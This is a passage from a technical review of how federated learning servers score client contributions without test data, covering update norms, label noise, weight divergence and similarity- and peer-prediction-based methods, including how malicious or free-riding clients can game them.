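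$$\eta^2 \sigma^2 \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} (1 - \eta)^{2j}$$

After five steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.19$\sigma$. This may be negligible for one parameter, but in a large model the noise adds up across parameters. Suppose the global model is already at the client's optimum and has a million parameters, each with curvature 1 and independent noise with $\sigma = 0.01$. The norm of the update will be about 1.85, larger than any client's in the table.

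Quadrupling the batch size halves this part of the norm if the number of steps stays the same. Two clients with equally useful data can therefore get different scores because one has enough memory for larger batches.

### Wrong labels

Random label errors can make an update's norm either smaller or larger, depending on the stage of training. A classifier turns its final scores into a probability for each class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the label vector, which has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient with respect to the parameters is a linear function of this difference.

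Suppose there are ten classes and 40% of the labels have changed at random to one of the other nine. Averaged over the possible errors, the label vector has 0.6 for the true class and 0.044 for each of the others. The length of the average difference is then as follows:

| Model | Correct labels | 40% random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, gives each class probability 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Certain of the true class | 0 | 0.42 |

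At first, wrong labels shorten the average gradient by 44% because their gradients point in many directions and partly cancel. Once the model has learned to distinguish the classes, correctly labelled data produce almost no gradient, while mislabelled data keep pulling the model away from the right answers.

Evidence from centralised training fits both parts of this account. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that larger batches made training more robust to wrong labels, and suggested that gradients from randomly mislabelled examples roughly cancel within a batch. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), gradients from correctly labelled examples point in more similar directions than those from mislabelled ones, so the model learns the correctly labelled examples first.

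When training continues until the model also fits the wrong labels, the distance from the initial parameters increases. Nagarajan and Kolter found that this distance was larger when more labels were wrong, and the effect was stronger with more data. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves a version of this for inputs that fall into clusters. If two nearly identical inputs have different labels, the network's output has to change sharply between them to fit both, which requires a large change in the parameters. A client that trains for only a few steps per round may never fit its wrong labels.

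*FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared federated training on CIFAR-10 with clean labels and with a 40% label error rate, using ten clients and the same learning rate in every setting. The global model moved farther per round when labels were wrong, with both IID and non-IID data. But that distance is the norm of the aggregate update when errors are spread over the whole federation, so the result does not show that a server could identify individual clients with bad labels.

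*Federated Noisy Client Learning* (Tam, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared clients by the squared distance between each client's trained model and the new global model, after averaging. The distance became small for clients with correct labels and stayed large for mislabelled ones. The paper's method, Fed-NCL, multiplies this distance by the client's training loss, divides by the number of examples and flags clients whose result is far above the mean. On CIFAR-10, when each client had a 30% chance of wrong labels, Fed-NCL reached 78% accuracy, compared with 51% for federated averaging. Fed-NCL also weights each layer separately and corrects labels, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the distance alone.

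Fed-NCL treats a large distance as a sign of bad labels, whereas FedGRA, the method of Chen, Tavallaie and colleagues, treats it as a sign of rare classes. The distance alone does not establish either cause. Tam and colleagues' distance from the new average also depends on what the other clients upload, so the only client with rare classes could look as suspicious as a mislabelled one.

### Distance from the start and from central training

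Newt's score, as Soltani and colleagues explain it, assumes that IID clients move farther than non-IID clients. This seems to conflict with Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, who found that parameters diverge more when data are less IID. But Newt measures distance from the model at the start of the round, whereas the 2018 work measures distance from a model trained centrally on everyone's data:

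$$\text{weight divergence} = \frac{\|x^{\text{fed}} - x^{\text{central}}\|}{\|x^{\text{central}}\|}$$

An example with two parameters shows that both claims can hold at once. Client A's data affect only the first parameter and client B's only the second, with losses $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 - 1)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(x_2 - 1)^2$. An IID client has equal shares of both kinds of data, so its loss is the average of the two and it follows the same path as central training. Every run starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1.

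| Local steps | A's distance from the start | IID client's distance from the start | A's distance from the central model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.31 | 0.93 |

The IID client's distance from the central model is always zero, so client A diverges more however many steps it takes. For about the first 20 steps, A also moves farther from the start, because all its data push the same parameter. But A eventually has nothing left to learn while the IID client still has two parameters to adjust, so after that the IID client has moved farther.

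Newt's assumption that a large norm suggests IID data cannot hold on average when each client takes a single step on all its data. The gradient on everyone's data is the weighted average of the clients' gradients, so its norm is at most the weighted average of their norms. Non-IID clients must therefore move at least as far on average as IID clients would. Only further local steps can reverse this order, so whether a large norm suggests IID data depends partly on how long clients train.

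### The 2018 bound

Zhao, Li and colleagues also proved a limit on how far federated and central training can drift apart. Let $x^f_m$ and $x^c_m$ be the federated and central parameters after $m$ rounds of $K$ steps each, and let $p_i$ be client $i$'s share of all examples. Then

$$\|x^f_m - x^c_m\| \le \sum_i p_i\, a_i^K \|x^f_{m-1} - x^c_{m-1}\| + \eta \sum_i p_i D_i \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} a_i^j\, G_{m,j}$$

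with

$$D_i = \sum_{y} |P_i(y) - P(y)|, \qquad a_i = 1 + \eta \sum_y P_i(y)\, \lambda_y$$

$P_i(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in client $i$'s data, and $P(y)$ is its share in all clients' data combined. The constant $\lambda_y$ limits how fast the average gradient for class $y$ changes with the parameters, and $G_{m,j}$ is the largest norm of any class's average gradient, $j + 1$ steps before the end of the central model's round.

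The first term is the gap from the previous round, which can grow because $a_i$ is at least 1. The second is the new gap caused by differences in class mix. It is zero if every client's class mix matches the overall mix. It is also zero if clients take only one step per round, because averaging their parameters is then the same as taking one central step.

Zhao, Li and colleagues call $D_i$ the earth mover's distance (EMD) between the class distributions. With ten equally common classes, a client's EMD is 0 if it has all ten in equal shares, 1.6 if it has two in equal shares, and 1.8 if it has only one.

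To test the effect of class mix, they divided each of three datasets among ten clients and varied the EMD. After one round, weight divergence rose with EMD in every layer, most strongly in the first convolutional layer and the last layer. The accuracy of the global model after 500 rounds fell slowly at first and then steeply:

| EMD | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Spoken keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
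| 1.08 | 98.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.62 | 97.6% | 69.1% | 75.7% |
| 1.8 | 92.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

These results show what happens to a whole federation as its data become less IID, but they do not test a client rating. In each run, all ten clients had the same EMD, since each client's class proportions were a shifted copy of the first client's. A server also couldn't calculate weight divergence, because it has no centrally trained model.

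The bound is loose when clients train locally for many steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda_y = 1$, gradients of length at most 1 and one class per client, it allows a new gap of 0.92 after five steps and 209 after fifty. On CIFAR-10 with one class per client, the accuracy lost fell only from 37.7 to 37.1 points when clients trained for five passes per round instead of one.

*FOCUS* (2020) extends the argument to clients with mislabelled data, on the grounds that wrong labels change a client's class distribution and so raise its EMD. This works if the errors change the class proportions. If a client has equal numbers of every class and its labels change uniformly at random, the expected proportions stay equal and its EMD is about zero, however many labels are wrong. The bound also assumes that examples with the same label look alike across clients, which mislabelling violates.

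The mix of classes in each client's data can easily hide finer differences between clients. In experments with one class per client, *Robust Federated Learning in Unreliable Wireless Networks* (2025) found that the squared norm of the model's gradient was hundreds to thousands of times larger than the average deviation of gradients within a class. In such a federation, if two clients had photographs of the same class but of different quality, that difference would probably have little effect on the norm.

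### Layers and architectures

The squared norm of an update is the sum of the squared norms of its layers, so a layer with many parameters can make up most of it. In McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network, one layer has about 97% of the parameters, and the last layer, which produces the class scores, has 0.3%. If every parameter changed by the same amount, the last layer would contribute 0.3% of the squared norm.

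Clients can differ more in some layers than in others. *Weight Divergence Driven Divide-and-Conquer Approach* (Chandran, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) measured divergence in each layer of a nine-layer image network over several rounds, based on the angle between parameter vectors. When one client had mostly grey images and the other mostly colour images, divergence was low in the early layers and began to rise around the fifth. With unbalanced classes, it was high in all layers. Tam and colleagues compared the features that each layer computes and found that mislabelled clients differed from clean ones most in the deeper layers. A single norm for the whole model cannot show which layers differ.

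The scale of the parameters can also be partly arbitrary. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive $a$, therefore,

$$\frac{v}{a}\, \text{ReLU}(a u x) = v\, \text{ReLU}(u x)$$

Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weight $u$ by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight $v$ by 10 leaves every prediction the same but changes the gradient. With squared-error loss, an input of $x = 1$ and an output error of $r$, the gradient with respect to $(u, v)$ is $(rv, ru)$. Its length is about $1.41r$ when both weights are 1, and about $10r$ when $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$.

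Rescaling a hidden unit can reverse the ranking of two clients that start from the same global model. Suppose the network has two hidden units, client A's data activate only the first with an error of 1, and client B's data activate only the second with an error of 0.5. If all weights are 1, A's gradient has length 1.41 and B's has length 0.71. After rescaling B's unit as above, B's gradient has length 5, so B now ranks first even though the global model makes the same predictions and neither client's data have changed.

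The path norm avoids this problem by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output before combining the paths, which cancels the factors of 10. However, it describes a model rather than an update, and it also depends on how training proceeds. In *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning* (2022), a proxy for the global model's path norm grew over the rounds on MNIST and was much larger under two other federated algorithms than under federated averaging.

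Dividing an update's norm by the number of parameters does not make networks of different sizes comparable. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, the distance from the initial parameters mostly stayed constant or fell as the network became wider. They calculate that the norm of the initial parameters grows with the square root of the width. If a network becomes four times as wide and moves the same distance, its change relative to the initial norm is about half as large. Any threshold for treating a norm as suspicious or valuable is therefore specific to one architecture.

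### When the norm is informative

If clients start from the same model and use the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, a larger norm mostly indicates that the global model fits the client's data worse. This also assumes that clients' labels are correct and that they honestly upload what they computed. The server can remove differences in training length by prescribing a number of steps instead of passes over the data, but the norm then largely stops reflecting how much data a client has. A client with a high norm may also contribute little, since clients that duplicate each other's data can both get high norms.

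*Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding* (Wilhelm, Yilmaz and Kao, 2026) tested whether gradient norms reflect image quality. Thirty clients had CIFAR-10 images with mildly different class mixes, and six of them had images with heavy random noise. In a trial round at the start, each client calculated the importance-sampling score from its per-example gradient norms, and the server then kept only clients with at least half the highest score. This removed the noisy clients, and the global model became more accurate. The noisy clients' gradient norms must therefore have been low.

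Oort, which uses training loss to select clients, kept choosing the same noisy clients because their losses were high. Fu and colleagues note that loss is a common substitute for the gradient norm, but here the two measures led to opposite choices. The result supports preferring clients with large norms, though only for one type of damage measured once at the start. The clients also had to calculate the score themselves, and Wilhelm and colleagues note that choosing the cut-off in practice would require a small representative dataset.

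The type of damage matters for other signals too. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (Scott, Luo and Ho, 2026) compared training loss with measures of the model's uncertainty on two image datasets. Within a client, a randomly chosen mislabelled example had a higher loss than a correctly labelled one 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on a dataset of house numbers. Uncertainty did no better than chance on this task. For noisy images, both signals worked only moderately, at 64% to 67%.

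Scott and colleagues did not test norms, but their method would suit such a test. They ranked the same clients both before and after their data were damaged, because non-IID clients can differ on a measure even when all their data are clean. Without the first ranking, a high norm among mislabelled clients could be wrongly attributed to their labels.

Update size can be a poor guide to quality even when the data stay fixed. *Understanding Trajectory Heterogeneity in Federated World Model Learning* (2026) compared federated algorithms that trained models to predict how an environment changes, with the data divided the same way for each. Errors were high both for algorithms whose updates stayed large and for those whose updates stayed small. One algorithm adds 0.9 times its previous accumulated update to each new aggregate update. In round five its updates were still about as large as at the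 start, and its mean error was 13% higher than that of federated averaging. The comparison is between algorithms, so it is only indirect evidence about clients.

Even a perfect measure of how poorly the global model fits a client's data would not show whether to include that client. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Tsai, Yen and Chen, 2026) simulated 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. When a tenth of the clients had only some of the classes, including them raised the final accuracy significantly, though training took more rounds. When 80% of the clients had some classes systematically mislabelled as the next class, including them could lower accuracy significantly. Both kinds of client have data that differ from the rest, but only the first kind is worth selecting. The paper's own quality score, which tests each client's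 model on data at the server, could not distinguish them either.

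## Comparing each client's update with the other updates

Two opposite updates can have the same norm. A server without test data cannot tell which direction is better, but it can compare the directions of different clients' updates. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\|\Delta_i\| \, \|\Delta_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because the formula divides by both norms, multiplying an update by 100 doesn't change its score. Longer training can change the score, but only by changing the update's direction.

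The comparison should use updates, not whole models. If two clients start from the parameters (10, 10) and their updates are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cosine between the updates is 0. The cosine between the trained models, (11, 10) and (10, 11), is 0.995 because both consist mostly of the common starting point. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a comparison of gradients, but its cosine formula compares models.

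### Similarity to the aggregate update

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, score each client by the cosine between its update and the aggregate. They call the underlying quantity the cosine gradient Shapley value (CGSV). In each round the server first gives all updates the same length $\Gamma$ and averages them with weights $r_i$ from the previous round:

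$$u_i = \Gamma \frac{\Delta_i}{\|\Delta_i\|}, \qquad u_N = \sum_i r_i u_i$$

It then computes each client's score $\psi_i = \cos(u_i, u_N)$ and updates the weights with a running average:

$$r_i \leftarrow \alpha r_i + (1 - \alpha)\,\psi_i$$

Finally, it divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.95$, so a single noisy round has little effect. The paper sets the starting weights to zero, which would make the first aggregate a zero vector, which has no direction. An implementation therefore has to start with nonzero weights, such as equal ones.

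Clients receive their reward as part of the model. The server sends client $i$ only the largest entries of the aggregate update and replaces the rest with zeros. For a model with $d$ parameters, the number of entries it keeps is

$$q_i = \left\lfloor d \, \frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)} \right\rfloor$$

The client with the highest weight gets the whole aggregate update. If the highest weight is 0.4, a client with a weight of 0.2 gets 52% of the entries at $\beta = 1$ and 57% at $\beta = 2$. As $\beta$ grows, the rewards become more equal.

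In one experiment, five clients each had 600 MNIST digits, and three of them had random errors in 20%, 40% and 60% of their labels. Those three had average scores of 0.194, 0.088 and 0.043, while the two clients with correct labels scored 0.331 and 0.342. The server withheld 83% of the entries from the client with the most errors and at most 3.5% from the clients with correct labels. This is a favourable case for the method, because clients with correct labels and similar data produce updates that point in similar directions, and random label errors make an update less like theirs.

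### The link to the Shapley value

To calculate Shapley values without test data, Xu and colleagues replace a group's test accuracy with the cosine between the group's combined update and the aggregate of all clients:

$$\nu(S) = \cos(u_S, u_N), \qquad u_S = \sum_{i \in S} r_i u_i$$

The exact CGSV is the Shapley value for this $\nu$, and $\psi_i$ is an approximation that avoids going through all $2^n$ groups. In the earlier example, clients A and B have the same pictures of the digits 0 to 6, and client C has the digits 7 to 9. If their updates are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal weights, the aggregate is (2/3, 1/3), so A and B each have a cosine of 0.89 with the aggregate and C has 0.45.

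| | Client A | Client B | Client C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect on accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value for accuracy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Exact CGSV | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Cosine to the aggregate, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Here the approximation is almost perfect, but both the approximate and exact CGSV put C much further behind than the Shapley value for accuracy does. Calculating CGSV exactly would not help, because the difference comes from measuring agreement with the group instead of accuracy.

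The general guarantee for the approximation is weak. Xu and colleagues prove that $\phi_i - L_i \psi_i \le I\Gamma^2$, where $\phi_i$ is the exact value and $L_i$ is a factor that nearly cancels when the scores are rescaled. The theorem requires $|u_i \cdot u_N| \ge 1/I$ for every client. Neither vector is longer than $\Gamma$, so their dot product is at most $\Gamma^2$ in absolute value, and $I$ must be at least $1/\Gamma^2$. The error bound is therefore at least 1, which is the sum of all clients' exact values. The theorem also does not cover updates at right angles to the aggregate.

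Another test used random vectors, and the approximation was faster and more accurate than estimating the exact values by sampling. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so all clients in this test had almost the same value, which made it an easy test for a method that has to tell clients apart.

### What the fairness experiments measured

Xu and colleagues call a reward scheme fair if clients with higher standalone accuracy end up with better models. They score fairness as 100 times the correlation between the clients' standalone accuracies and the accuracies of the models they end up with. They used two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two sets of film reviews. In some runs the clients had different amounts of data, and in others they had equal amounts but different numbers of classes. The cosine method scored above 80 in every setting. A method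 that estimated Shapley values from validation accuracy scored slightly higher in a few settings, but its calculations took up to 141 times as long as training. The cosine method added at most 40% to the training time.

However, standalone accuracy, like the cosine, can undervalue a client with rare data. A client with only one rare class does badly alone on a test with ten classes, so a method that gives it a low score looks fair when judged by standalone accuracy. In the example with A, B and C, the cosine and standalone accuracy rank the clients in the same order, which is the reverse of their order by leave-one-out effect.

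The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. On MNIST, with ten clients holding different numbers of classes, average client accuracy was 74% with the cosine method at $\beta = 1$ and 53% with federated averaging. But the paper reports 93% for the best client under federated averaging, which sends every client the same model, so the average and best accuracy should be equal. The measurements were probably taken after each client's last local training. If so, they show the accuracy of the clients' locally trained models, but not of the shared model.

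### Removing clients with a low reputation

*A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2020) describes an earlier method, RFFL, that uses the same cosine and running average to exclude clients. The running average is the client's reputation. The server weights updates by reputation and permanently removes any client whose reputation falls below $1/(3N)$, where $N$ is the number of clients. This threshold is a third of an equal share, or 0.033 with ten clients. Each remaining client downloads a number of entries proportional to its reputation, and the server subtracts the client's own weighted update from what the client receives.

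RFFL did well against crude attacks. When two attackers joined ten honest clients and multiplied their updates by −100, the honest clients still reached 92% to 94% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 10% under federated averaging. RFFL scales all updates to the same length, which removes the factor of 100, and the minus sign makes the attackers' cosines negative. RFFL also took no more than five rounds to remove clients that uploaded uniform random numbers. It often failed to remove attackers who only labelled the digit 1 as 7, because nine tenths of their digits still had correct labels.

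The method depends on honest clients dominating the aggregate. In a run with ten honest clients and eleven attackers that mislabelled the digit 1, the honest clients reached 93.5% accuracy and classified no 1s as 7s. They probably escaped the attack because RFFL had expelled them, after which they trained alone. In almost all of the further runs, which had five honest clients and two, five or ten such attackers, the honest clients' reputations fell below the threshold and only the attackers stayed in the federation.

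### Rare data

Scoring clients by how similar their updates are to the average update favours those with common data. Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* that this can undervalue "Mavericks", clients with rare but informative classes, because their updates are atypical. One response is to compare update directions separately for each class in the last layer.

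The running average can make the problem worse, because a low score reduces a client's weight in the aggregate, which lowers its next cosine. Suppose A, B and C start with equal weights, each repeats its own update direction every round, and the server uses $\alpha = 0.95$. C's weight falls from 0.33 to 0.21 after 10 rounds and 0.13 after 20. RFFL's rule sets the threshold at 0.11 for three clients, so the server would expel C in round 24, even though only C has the digits 7 to 9.

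Real updates change direction during training, so a low score may not last. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with three clients, the one with the most classes scored low at first but recovered quickly. Unlike C's data, however, that client's data overlapped with the other clients' data.

FedCE, a method for medical images, rewards differences instead. Jiang, Roth and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation*, remove client $i$ from the aggregate before comparing:

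$$\Gamma_i^{\cos} = 1 - \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_{-i}), \qquad \Delta_{-i} = \frac{\Delta - p_i \Delta_i}{1 - p_i}$$

where $\Delta$ is the aggregate update and $p_i$ is the client's weight in it. If a client moves in the same direction as everyone else, removing it hardly changes the direction of the aggregate, so it scores zero. Scaled to sum to 1, the scores in the example are 0.18 for A and B and 0.63 for C.

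Removing the client's own update from the aggregate matters because the update would otherwise be compared partly with itself. C's update is orthogonal to A's and B's, so its cosine of 0.45 with the full aggregate comes entirely from its own share.

A client that uploads random numbers also moves in a direction unlike the others. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second score, which tests a model built without client $i$'s parameters on that client's own validation images and measures its error. They either multiply the two scores or add them. The second score requires labelled data, so FedCE as a whole is not data-free. Each client computes both of its scores, so the server has to trust them. If a client's labels are wrong, the predictions of a good model built from the other clients' parameters will not match those labels, and the client may score high on both measures. Jiang and colleagues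 leave clients with noisy data to future work.

They tested FedCE on eye photographs from six sources and prostate scans from six institutions. For each dataset they compared the clients' leave-one-out effects with each method's client weights:

| Correlation with leave-one-out, × 100 | Eye photographs | Prostate scans |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | −39.8 | 3.0 |
| CGSV | −44.5 | −1.9 |
| FedCE, product of both scores | 94.9 | 93.1 |
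| FedCE, sum of both scores | 96.3 | 93.5 |

With only six clients, CGSV's correlations are not statistically distinguishable from zero. They suggest that similarity to the aggregate was a poor indicator of which clients were hard to replace, but not that it reliably ranked clients in reverse order. Jiang and colleagues do not report correlations for FedCE's direction score alone, so FedCE's agreement with the leave-one-out effect may come largely from testing models on client data.

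One eye clinic's images differed strongly from the rest. When the clinic trained alone, the Dice score on these images was 80. This score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 100. It fell to 41 under federated averaging and 34 under CGSV. The product version of FedCE gave the clinic more weight, which helped, but the score of 57 was still lower than when the clinic trained alone.

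Other methods treat similarity as suspicious. Soltani and colleagues describe FoolsGold as a check for non-IID data, where honest clients' updates should differ. It excludes clients that upload similar updates in every round, on the assumption that one attacker may control them all. Xu and Lyu tested FoolsGold on IID digits with ten honest clients and two that mislabelled the digit 1, and the best client reached only 9.8% accuracy. High similarity can thus result from good data, redundant data or coordinated cheating, and telling which requires knowing something about the clients.

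### Estimating a robust reference first

An attacker that sends a very long update can turn an ordinary average towards itself. CGSV prevents this by making all updates equally long. FRECA, from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, instead estimates a reference update that gives outliers little weight. It uses an earlier algorithm called FedTruth, which repeats three steps until the result stops changing:

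1. Measure the distance $d_i$ from each update to the current reference and divide it by the sum of all distances to get $p_i$.
2. Give client $i$ the weight $a_i = g(p_i) / \sum_j g(p_j)$, where $g$ is a decreasing function.
3. Make the weighted average of the updates the new reference.

Zhang and colleagues use straight-line distance and $g(p) = 1/p$. With these choices, the steps are a standard way to find the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. One extreme update can shift this point much less than it can shift an average.

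The first of FRECA's two scores is the final weight $a_i$. If three clients are at distance 1 from the reference and a fourth is at distance 10, their weights are 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.03. In an experiment with eight IID clients, one attacker multiplied its parameters by a factor such as 10 and received a weight close to zero.

The second score, called net contribution, combines the weight with the distance. The server first computes each client's share of the weighted distances:

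$$\ell_i = \frac{g(p_i)\, d_i}{\sum_j g(p_j)\, d_j}$$

The net contribution is proportional to $1/\ell_i$. If $g(p) = 1/p$, then $g(p_i)\,d_i$ is the sum of all distances for every client $i$, so all clients get the same share and the same net contribution, including the one at distance 10 in the example. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report net contributions that differed between clients and mostly resembled Shapley or leave-one-out values. The published formula cannot produce those differences with the published choices, but it could with another function they mention, $g(p) = -\log p$.

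Like similarity to the average, the weights can be low for honest clients with unusual data. In another experiment, six clients had one class each and two had two classes each, with the same number of examples per class. The two clients with two classes received low weights, even though they had more data. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights can identify outliers and therefore attackers, but these two clients were honest.

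### Agreement beyond chance

Peer prediction is a technique for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check the answers. A client earns more when its reports help to predict those of other clients. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020) describes the aim as making honesty an equilibrium, in which telling the truth is each client's best choice if the others are honest too. Early versions for federated learning compared the models' predictions on test data. *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares the parameter changes themselves, using a method called Pairwise Correlated Agreement (PCA). This method is unrelated to principal component analysis, which has the same abbreviation.

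The server first rounds every entry of every update to one of $h$ values. It needs the rounded numbers only for scoring and can still average the original ones. For each client it then picks several other clients at random as peers, and scores each pair as follows:

1. Split the parameters at random into two halves. In each half, count how often client $i$ has value $a$ where peer $j$ has value $b$, and compute the excess over chance, $M(a,b) = P(a,b) - P(a)P(b)$.
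2. Set $s(a,b) = 1$ if $M(a,b)$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Pairs of values that occur together more often than chance thus count as agreement.
3. Take a parameter from a random "bonus" set and look up $s$ for the two clients' values there.
4. Take two different parameters from a separate "penalty" set, one for each client, look up $s$ for those values and subtract it.
5. Average the differences over all bonus parameters and peers.

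The server estimates $s$ from one half of the parameters and uses it to score the other half. If it used the same half for both, a value that occurs only once would always count as agreement, because the count would include the parameter being scored.

The expected score for a pair of clients is the sum of all positive entries of $M$. Suppose clients report only up or down, and each reports both equally often. If two honest clients agree on 80% of the parameters, both report up on 40% and both report down on another 40%. Independent reports would produce each combination on 25% of the parameters, so $M$ is 0.15 for each of the two matching combinations and −0.15 for each of the other two. The expected score is therefore 0.3, which equals the probability that the clients agree on the same parameter (0.8) minus the probability that they agree on different parameters (0.5).

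A client that reports at random agrees with its peer half the time, whether their reports are compared on the same parameter or on different ones, so it scores 0. Subtracting the second agreement rate from the first also removes the incentive to always report the most common value. If 90% of a peer's values are up, a client that always reports up agrees with it 90% of the time in both comparisons and again scores 0.

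Comparing clients with their peers instead of the aggregate still gives low scores to clients with rare data. If A and B score 0.3 with each other and neither agrees with C more than expected by chance, averaging over both peers gives A and B 0.15 and C zero. C scores lower than under CGSV because CGSV compares it with an aggregate that includes its own update.

### The truthfulness theorem

Lv and colleagues describe a client's strategy by the probability of reporting value $r$ when the true value is $a$. If this probability doesn't depend on $a$, the strategy is uninformed, as when a client skips training and uploads random numbers. Honest reporting and adding noise to a real update are both informed strategies.

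Their theorem concerns payments that rise with the score. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, a client that reports honestly among honest peers earns strictly more than with any uninformed strategy, and at most $\varepsilon$ less than with any other informed strategy. The number of samples must be of the order of

$$\frac{9 h^2 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The paper omits the proof for lack of space. Each sample is a parameter, and the number of samples required grows quickly with the number of rounded values, $h$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression is about 170,000 for $h = 8$ and about 180 million for $h = 256$, not counting any constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. The two experiments used these values of $h$, and the network in the first had only 159,010 parameters. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is also large compared with an honest score like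 0.3.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that dishonest clients earn less. If one client reverses every value, it agrees with its honest peer on only 20% of the parameters. The server finds that the two clients' values are usually opposite, so it counts opposite values as agreement and awards the same 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even though the reversed update moves the model in the wrong direction.

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this weakness for correlated agreement, the general method that Lv and colleagues adapted. One client that reversed its signs made the global model worse and still received full payment. The paper's alternative, KFCA, counts only equal values as agreement, so the client with reversed signs would score 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. KFCA also needs no estimate of $M$.

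KFCA makes more assumptions. It requires equal values to occur together more often than they would by chance, and unequal values less often. It also requires more than half the clients to be honest, since a dishonest majority could reverse its signs together. Witt and colleagues also assume that each parameter has one correct direction for all clients and that clients' errors are independent given that direction. Clients with nearly identical data may well make the same errors, which would raise their agreement without making their updates more useful.

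### Whether parameters are interchangeable

Subtracting clients' agreement on different parameters correctly accounts for chance agreement only if the parameters are interchangeable. Lv and colleagues assume that parameter values are independent and identically distributed. They tested this on a model from Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, by comparing two randomly chosen parameters. A test for correlation gave a p-value of 0.185, and a test for a difference in distribution gave 0.343. Because both were above 0.05, they concluded that the data adequately support the assumption.

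But a high p-value only means that the test found no clear evidence against independence. Tests often miss real dependence when there is little data or the dependence is weak. Testing two parameters also provides little evidence about a whole network. Parameters in one layer may all change much more than those in another, and parameters that feed the same hidden unit all stop changing when that unit is inactive.

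A free rider can exploit such patterns. Suppose half the parameters are in a layer where 90% of an honest client's values change noticeably in a round, and half are in a layer where only 10% do. The server rounds each value to "changed" or "unchanged", and each client's values change independently of the other clients' values. Two honest clients then agree on the same parameter with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and on different parameters with probability 0.5, so they score 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. A free rider could report "changed" throughout the first layer and "unchanged" throughout the second. It would agree with an honest client 90% of the time on the same parameter and 50% on different ones, so it would score 0.40, higher than the honest clients, without having any data.

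The theorem does not cover this free rider because what the free rider reports depends on the parameter. Lv and colleagues set such strategies aside in a footnote, arguing that users usually cannot work out how a particular parameter in a complex network relates to their own interest. A free rider doesn't need to know that to copy an earlier update. In ordinary federated averaging, it can subtract the previous global model from the current one to get the last aggregate update, then upload that. If honest updates point in similar directions from round to round, the copy will agree with them more often than chance.

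### Results on MNIST and Taobao

When Fed-PCA averages the updates, it gives a client with score $Q_i$ a weight proportional to $e^{\alpha Q_i}$, regardless of the data size the client reports. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly scores affect weights. Fed-PCA used $\alpha = 10$ for MNIST, where a client with a score of 0.3 gets about 20 times the weight of a client with a score of zero. It used $\alpha = 100$ for Taobao, where a score difference of 0.02 gives a client more than seven times the weight.

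Lv and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, split them into blocks of 300, and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, 20 of which trained in each round. Free riders uploaded random numbers from a normal distribution. When free riders made up no more than 20% of clients, their average weight was nearly zero, while federated averaging gave every client 0.05. When they made up half, their weight rose but stayed below 0.05. Honest clients' scores also fall, because peers who are free riders provide no useful comparison.

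When all clients were honest, Fed-PCA reached an accuracy of 0.9421 after 100 rounds, compared with 0.9458 for federated averaging. Using agreement instead of data size thus lowered accuracy only slightly, even though the data were strongly non-IID. But each digit filled about 20 blocks, so many clients held each digit, and the test did not include a client with rare data.

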